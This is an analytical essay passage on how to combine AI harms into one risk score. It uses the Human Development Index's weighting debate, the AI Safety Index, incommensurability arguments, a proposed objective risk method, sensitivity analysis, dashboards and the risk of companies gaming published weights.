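The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to counteract commercial incentives by putting reputational pressure on companies. More companies now answer its survey, which is one sign that they care about the index. Three of seven answered for the summer 2025 edition. Five of eight answered for the following edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, which had taken part in earlier editions, did not.

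Some companies have also made changes that the institute recommended in its index. In summer 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute advised Anthropic and others to do the same. By the 2026 edition Anthropic had published one. The index may have contributed, but new state laws also required more openness from AI companies, and nobody has separated the two effects.

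The index did not stop companies from weakening their promises to pause. Its 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done so. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C in summer 2025 to B- in summer 2026. Reviewers considered its framework the most detailed, which may have outweighed the weaker promise.

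Under SaferAI's published weights, a company can easily offset a weaker pause policy with better documentation in other areas. Anthropic had half marks for its pause policy in the 2025 file, and losing them all would have lowered its score by 1.6 points out of 100. The AI Safety Index reviewers probably made a similar trade-off in their grades, but nobody outside the panel can check how much weight they gave to a promise to pause.

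## Whether to combine contested harms in one number

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries since 1990 with the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income. Unlike the AI Safety Index, the HDI has a published formula, so anyone who knows some calculus can work out every trade-off. After UNDP changed the formula in 2010, an economist calculated that an extra year of life expectancy added as much to Zimbabwe's score as an extra 51 cents of yearly income per person.

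### How UNDP calculates the HDI

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a minimum and a maximum for each measure. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years and income per person from $100 to $75,000. Two measures of schooling start at zero and end at 15 and 18 years. UNDP converts a country's result on each measure into an index from 0 to 1:

I = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

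It uses the logarithm of income, because an extra dollar probably does less for people who already have a lot. It averages the two schooling indices, and then takes the geometric mean of health, education and income:

HDI = (Ihealth × Ieducation × Iincome)^(1/3)

Benin's three indices for 2023 are 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which gives an HDI of 0.515.

Before 2010, UNDP added the three indices and divided by three, so a country with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scored the same as one with 0.5 on all three. Under the geometric mean, the first country scores 0.36, because a very low value in one dimension pulls down the product.

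In both versions the three dimensions have equal weights, but this doesn't tell a reader how much income makes up for a lost year of life. Differentiating the new formula gives that exchange rate, for small changes, as

Y × ln(Y / Ymin) / (L − Lmin)

where Y is income per person and L is life expectancy. In the 2010 report Zimbabwe had an income of $176, barely above that year's minimum of $163, and a life expectancy of about 47. The formula gives 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about 50 cents.

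In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra yearly income per person would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in each country's HDI. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. If Zimbabwe's government had raised yearly income by 52 cents per person but shortened life expectancy by a year, the country's HDI would have gone up.

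Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean caused most of the fall in the implied value of an extra year of life. But that value also depends heavily on the minimum income used in the formula. If UNDP had set the minimum at $100 in 2010 and changed nothing else, an extra year of life in Zimbabwe would have been valued at about $3.70.

### The defenders' replies

Critics wrote in the Aid Watch blog post *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010) that UNDP considered Zimbabweans' lives "worth 50 cents." Rodriguez, who led research on the reports, replied for UNDP in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010) that an extra year of life expectancy is not the same as a life, and he is plainly right about this.

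His main reply was that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do with their lives, and not what anything is worth. Income adds very little to these capabilities once people can afford food, clothing and shelter. He also defended the geometric mean, arguing that improvements in health should count for more after an HIV epidemic has devastated a country's health. Under the old formula, they counted for the same as before.

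I think the second of these points is stronger than the first. Calling the HDI an index of capabilities changes what the exchange rate means, but 51 cents a year would still have to add as much to a Zimbabwean's capabilities as a year of life expectancy, which is hard to believe. Ravallion (2010) also found the position inconsistent in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. UNDP's complaint about the old formula was that it let one dimension substitute too freely for another, so if trade-offs didn't matter, UNDP would have had no reason to replace it.

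Fleurbaey's *On Human Development Indicators* (2018) offers a more careful defence. Anyone given an extra year of life would rather live it with Italian incomes and schools than with Zimbabwean ones, so the year adds more to a life in Italy. This doesn't make saving lives in Italy more urgent, because urgency depends on a second step, which combines the countries' scores and gives priority to the worst off. UNDP publishes the scores without taking this step, and Fleurbaey thinks this misleads readers.

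This separation is useful, and it would help with the QALY too, where the value of an added year also depends on the quality of the life. However, it only helps with comparisons between countries. A Zimbabwean minister who used the HDI to choose between two policies at home would still give up a year of life expectancy for 52 cents, even if Zimbabwe had priority over Italy.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean, under which an extra year of life expectancy adds the same amount to the index in every country. He cites a calculation by Ravallion that, under the newer formula, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country if its income and schooling stayed the same. But under the arithmetic mean, the dollar value of an extra year would still have been about 460 times as high in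 the richest country as in the poorest, because income enters as a logarithm, which makes that value proportional to income. To make it equal everywhere, UNDP would have to count an extra dollar equally in Zimbabwe and Qatar, which few people want.

Ravallion preferred a different formula, by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares it with the HDI and finds that Chakravarty's formula has more sensible trade-offs, but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. The paper proposes another index to fix both problems. After more than twenty years of expert scrutiny, economists still disagreed about how to combine three well-measured things that everyone agrees are good. AI harms are more numerous, and nobody measures most of them nearly as well.

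### Why people want one number

Amartya Sen, who helped to design the HDI, had doubts about putting so much into one number. He later recalled that Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who started UNDP's reports, convinced him that only a single figure could compete with national income for attention. Haq seems to have been right, since Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, credit the index's popularity partly to its simplicity. The index can also start arguments about how governments use their countries' income. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Croatia, which ranked 21 places above Kuwait in the 2019 index with less than half the income per person. That gives Kuwaitis a reason to ask what their government does with the money.

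Combining harms in one number can also reveal a bad weighting, as it did with the DALY's age weights. Ravallion could calculate the 51 cents because UNDP had published its formula.

The usual argument for a single number is that decisions trade harms off anyway. A company that can fix only one of the four invented hazards has to leave three alone, whether or not it writes down a weight. I find this mostly convincing, but a decision only narrows the range of possible weights, while a composite index requires exact ones. If the company agrees with the scores and fixes the hiring screen before the data leak, this shows only that its weight on rights exceeds its weight on money plus a fifth of its weight on mass-scale harm. Its weight on rights could be slightly higher than that sum or many times higher.

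Ease of use can also be a drawback. Governments have long treated gross domestic product (GDP), the most successful single number, as a measure of welfare, although it was never meant to be one. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) quotes a prediction from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that people will go on developing composite indicators "despite their many deficiencies" because they are useful. The consequences of relying on a bad one therefore matter. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warn that a simple overall result may tempt politicians into simplistic policies, and advise them to look at the component indicators as well.

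### Harms with no common unit

Philosophers call two values incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose that neither of two options seems better. If they are equal, a slight improvement to one should make it better than the other. If it doesn't, the two options were not equal.

Suppose a safety board compares a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 1,000 people with warehouse software that breaks ten people's wrists. The members can't say which is worse. Someone then corrects the first figure to 1,001. If the two harms had been equal, the hiring tool would now be worse, but I doubt any member would change their mind. A composite index can't represent this judgment, because it gives each harm a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

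There may be a right way to weigh these harms against each other that the board doesn't know. Even so, by using a single exchange rate, the board would claim more knowledge than its members have.

People can sometimes compare such harms without a common unit. A thousand deaths, for example, are worse than one wrongful rejection. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. For a risk score, this suggests using a range of exchange rates. The board might agree that a broken wrist is worse than one wrongful rejection but not as bad as 10,000, and leave open where between those limits the rate falls.

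Raz also argued that some commitments partly consist in refusing to trade. On his view, a person who would give up a friend for the right sum doesn't understand friendship. People may feel the same about a right not to be tortured. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a proposal for measuring progress by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, includes indicators of human rights but warns that torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics." The group wants governments to supplement the indicators with qualitative monitoring and strong institutions. For AI, bans like those in the EU's AI Act serve this purpose. But a regulator with twenty inspectors still has to divide them between looking for banned systems and looking for dangerous machinery.

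### False precision

When the report's first example averages the weights of the insurer, regulator, developer and workers, the work-pace software scores 3.975 and the data leak 3.775. If an assessor had rated the software's injuries at 6 instead of 7, the software would score 3.75 and the leak would rank first. Real assessors often differ by more than a point on a ten-point scale, so the decimals make the ranking look more certain than it is.

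Such a score depends on other value judgments besides its weights. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make a value judgment about how much evidence is enough, because evidence is never conclusive. He thought they should demand more when a mistake would be worse, for example when testing a drug for poison rather than checking a batch of belt buckles. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is a good model for AI risk. Experts could estimate how likely each harm is, and someone else could set the weights.

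Still, value judgments can affect the scores as well as the weights. In a 2000 paper on inductive risk, Heather Douglas described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from an experiment on the pollutant dioxin, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the borderline cases as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that people get ill. An AI auditor faces the same choice when it is unclear whether a chatbot's advice counts as manipulation. The hazard's score for manipulation therefore reflects a view about which mistake is worse, even before anyone applies a weight.

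### Can AI risk assessment be objective?

Murphy and Matthews (2026) try to remove as much of this judgment as they can in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a paper from a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They cite evidence that people underestimate risks, and add that teams building AI systems have reasons to do so, since a high rating can delay a launch. They also cite a 2025 US executive order that requires AI models bought by the federal government to be free from ideological bias. The order is about what models produce, and Murphy and Matthews themselves extend its standard to risk assessment.

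Instead of asking a team how bad a failure would be, they ask about observable facts. Their list has 64 factors, such as how many people a system affects, how sensitive its data is and how hard mistakes are to correct. As a rule of thumb, a risk starts at level 1 and goes up one level for each factor that applies, to a maximum of 5. If a system has many users and its data is both very sensitive and very valuable, the impact of a leak is at least 1 + 3 = 4. The overall score could then be

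Risk = Likelihood × Impact × (1 − Control effectiveness / 5)

with each part rated from 1 to 5.

This should make ratings easier to audit. If a team claims that a system has few users, an outsider can check. Two assessors with the same documents would probably give more similar answers than two who rely on instinct, though Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

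But a consistent rule can still favor some harms over others. Adding one level per factor weights the factors equally, so a large number of users counts as much as extremely sensitive data. A leak of a million email addresses and a leak of forty people's psychiatric records could both be rated level 2. Similarly, if the list has three factors that apply to data leaks and only two that apply to discrimination, a leak can reach level 4 while discrimination stops at level 3, however many people it hurts. Someone also has to decide how many users count as "high".

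The last part of the formula, the team's rating of its own controls, leaves the most room for wishful thinking. A hazard with the highest likelihood and impact scores 5 × 5 × 0.2 = 5 if the team rates its controls at 4, and 5 × 5 × 0 = 0 if it rates them at 5. A team that wants to launch can therefore answer honestly about its users and data and still bring the risk score to zero by being optimistic about its safeguards.

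Murphy and Matthews aim to reduce unnecessary subjective judgment, and they call eliminating it entirely "neither possible nor desirable". Reducing it is a sensible goal for estimates of fact, such as how many people a system affects. But observable facts alone can't settle how many leaked records are as bad as a broken wrist.

### No neutral default

If nobody can prove that one set of weights is right, it seems fair to weight every harm equally or to give every party an equal say. The table applies both ideas to the four hazards, along with one small variation on each idea.

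| Weights | Data leak | Hiring screen | Work pace | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each of the four dimensions | 3.25 | 3.0 | 3.75 | **4.0** |
| Equal weights, with money split into two dimensions | **4.2** | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Average of the four parties' weights | 3.775 | 3.6 | **3.975** | 3.45 |
| The same average, with a second developer | 3.54 | 3.18 | 3.52 | **4.04** |

The mass-casualty attack ranks first under equal weights and last under the average. Both procedures sound impartial, and a company that wanted either result could in good faith defend the procedure that produces it.

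Each procedure also depends on an earlier decision about what to count. In the second row, an analyst lists losses to businesses and losses to consumers separately and gives each hazard its original money score on both. Money now has two fifths of the total weight, and the data leak ranks first. In the last row, another developer with the same weights as the first joins the discussion, and the attack moves from last place to first.

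The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats weights as value judgments whatever method produces them. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP agrees about equal weights, which it calls transparent but "essentially arbitrary". The group also considers letting the data determine the weights, for instance with a statistical method that finds which indicators tend to rise and fall together. Doing so only hides the judgment. If leaks and fraud often occur together, an analyst may be able to use one indicator for both, but can't infer from this how bad either is compared with an injury.

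### Publishing weights and exchange rates

No set of weights is neutral, so an organisation that ranks AI hazards should publish its weights and the exchange rates they imply in ordinary units, such as how many dollars or leaked records its score treats as equal to one serious injury. The HDI shows why publishing the weights alone is not enough. UNDP's three equal weights were public all along, but Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, expected that most users would not realise how little longevity now counted in poor countries. Someone who sees a figure such as "$29,000 per injury" can object to it without knowing calculus.

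The main drawback is for the organisation, because critics can attack a published exchange rate between harms as easily as they attacked the QALY's weights. Some organisations will respond by publishing nothing, and others may adjust the weights until no exchange rate looks embarrassing, even if the resulting ranking makes less sense.

### Testing how far a ranking depends on its weights

Readers can use sensitivity analysis to judge how much to trust a ranking. In *Rank robustness of composite indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found that some countries' relative positions in the HDI stay the same under any change of weights, while others change easily. A country that does better than another on all three dimensions ranks higher whatever the weights are. None of the four AI hazards scores higher than another on every dimension, so changing the weights can reverse any comparison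 between them.

In related work, Foster, McGillivray and Seth measure how easily this happens. An analyst starts with one set of weights and assumes that a share of the total, ε, could go anywhere. With equal weights, the attack leads the work-pace software by 0.25. The worst case for the attack puts all the free weight on rights, where it is 5 points behind. Its lead therefore survives only if

0.25 × (1 − ε) − 5 × ε > 0

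which means that ε has to be below about 4.8%. The attack's lead over the data leak survives until ε reaches 13%. Someone who is even 5% unsure about equal weights can't be confident that the attack belongs above the work-pace software.

Testing how a ranking of hazards changes across a range of weights takes little effort, but an analyst who wants a firm ranking can choose a narrow range and report that the result is robust. A wide range may leave almost none of the order firm. In either case, newspapers will probably print the ranking without the range.

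### Separate rankings and dashboards

Another option is to publish a separate ranking for each of the four stakeholders. Readers would see that the regulator and the workers disagree about values, and nobody would mistake an average for a consensus. But someone still has to act, and an official with four rankings can pick whichever supports the decision she has already made and say that she consulted everyone. Each ranking is also a composite. The workers' ranking, for example, has to combine the priorities of a warehouse picker worried about his back with those of a translator worried about losing her job.

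A dashboard reports each dimension separately and leaves readers to combine them, much as Mantelero's method scores each right by itself. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP chose this approach in May 2026, with 31 indicators, including homicides, clean water and loneliness. It also wanted one or a few headline figures to report alongside GDP, but its members couldn't agree on any. One option would have adjusted household income for inequality. Another would also have reduced a country's score for poor results in areas such as health, but researchers haven't yet estimated how much weight people would give to some of those areas.

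The group admits that readers can't tell from a dashboard whether a country is better off overall if one indicator improves while another gets worse. In Bizikova and Adhikari's review of reactions to the report, some commentators thought governments would keep relying on GDP unless they had an equally simple alternative, while others thought any single figure would defeat the purpose.

Readers of a dashboard also weight its indicators, often without noticing. A minister who says that 20 of the 31 indicators have improved has given them all equal weight, so less loneliness counts as much as fewer murders. The count also depends on which indicators were chosen. Nearly half come directly from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, partly because countries already collect the data. A dashboard of AI harms built the same way would have several indicators for security breaches, which companies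 log, and perhaps none for workers dismissed by software.

### Ranking only what everyone agrees on

Sen's work on social choice suggests a way to rank hazards without settling on one set of weights. People agree on which sets of weights are reasonable, then rank one hazard above another only if it scores higher under every one of those sets. The result is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked.

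This method ranks none of the six pairs under the four parties' weights, because at least one party disagrees with the others on each pair. The developer alone prevents agreement on the three pairs that include the attack, which the insurer, the regulator and the workers all rank last. Only the regulator disagrees that the work-pace software is worse than the hiring screen.

Unlike an average, the method never implies agreement that doesn't exist. But it helps least when people disagree, which is usually when they want a ranking. It also gives a veto to anyone whose weights count as reasonable. An AI company that didn't want to be told to fix its hiring tool would only have to insist on weights that rank hiring low.

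A partial ordering is more useful with a long list of hazards. If a regulator has 200 complaints to investigate, many will be worse than others on every dimension or under any sensible weights. Staff could rank those first without arguing about values, then discuss the remaining pairs. But they would need to watch for important complaints that stay unranked because nobody wants to discuss them.

### Who should choose the weights?

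A regulator with money for one project has to choose between two unranked hazards. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes two ways to find weights instead of just assuming them. One is deliberation among experts, policymakers or the public. This makes the judgments explicit and may make them more legitimate, but the result depends on how the organisers frame the question and whom they invite. The other derives weights from people's preferences, using surveys, behaviour or statistics on life satisfaction. As the experiments on hiring and surveillance showed, these estimates depend on the options researchers offer and on what people are able to refuse.

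As with the MIT panel's severity anchors, knowing how likely a harm is doesn't qualify experts to decide how much it matters. The people who bear the harm have a much better claim to be heard on how much it matters, because they know what it is like and didn't choose the risk.

But I don't think they should decide alone. In the invented example, the workers put no weight on mass-scale harm, although an attack could kill them too. They probably answered as employees, and might give different weights as parents or citizens. Any group that represents one harm is likely to neglect others, and some people at risk, such as those in other countries, won't be consulted.

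A public regulator could have a panel that includes affected people set a range for each exchange rate. Officials who answer to voters would then choose a rate within that range and give reasons. The panel would need time, payment and independent advice, and its members would have to compare concrete amounts of harm, as in swing weighting. This process is slow and expensive, so it is worth using only for rankings that direct a lot of money or decide which systems people have to live with. A company that ranks bugs in its own software can choose its own weights, as long as other people don't bear most of the harm.

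Fleurbaey's two steps could also help such a panel. The panel could first ask how much a harm damages the life of the person who suffers it, and then decide how much priority to give people who are already badly off. Losing a week's pay does more damage to a delivery rider than to an executive, and the rider may also deserve extra priority. Keeping the questions separate would let the panel agree on the first even if its members disagreed about the second.

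### Gaming and lobbying

Publishing the weights lets companies see which improvements would most help their scores. That is partly the purpose, but companies can also see what they can neglect and how to look safer without being safer. Under Murphy and Matthews's method, a company could divide one large system into several smaller deployments, each with too few users to trigger the factor for scale. The ratings would fall even though the same people faced the same risk. Assessors can respond by adding up the users of related deployments and by checking what happened to people afterwards, but both take more work than reading a form.

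A single score also benefits lobbyists. With the four parties' average weights, moving less than 0.02 of the total weight from injury to money ranks the data leak above the work-pace software. A cybersecurity company would have good reason to ask for that change and could easily present it as a technical correction, and warehouse workers would be unlikely to hear about the request.

Officials who have seen the scores may also be tempted to decide which hazard should come first and then find weights to justify it. They could do this for any of the four hazards, since each comes first under somebody's weights. To prevent this, an agency can fix its weights before assessors start scoring, keep them for a set period, and publish every request to change them along with its answer. However, the agency may then be stuck for a year or two with a weight that everyone can see is wrong.

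Keeping the weights secret would make gaming harder for outsiders, but it wouldn't affect everyone equally. A large developer that employs former regulators can guess fairly well what an agency cares about, and a hiring-software company can try several versions of its paperwork to see which passes. A rejected job applicant can't find out in either way how much her rejection counted.
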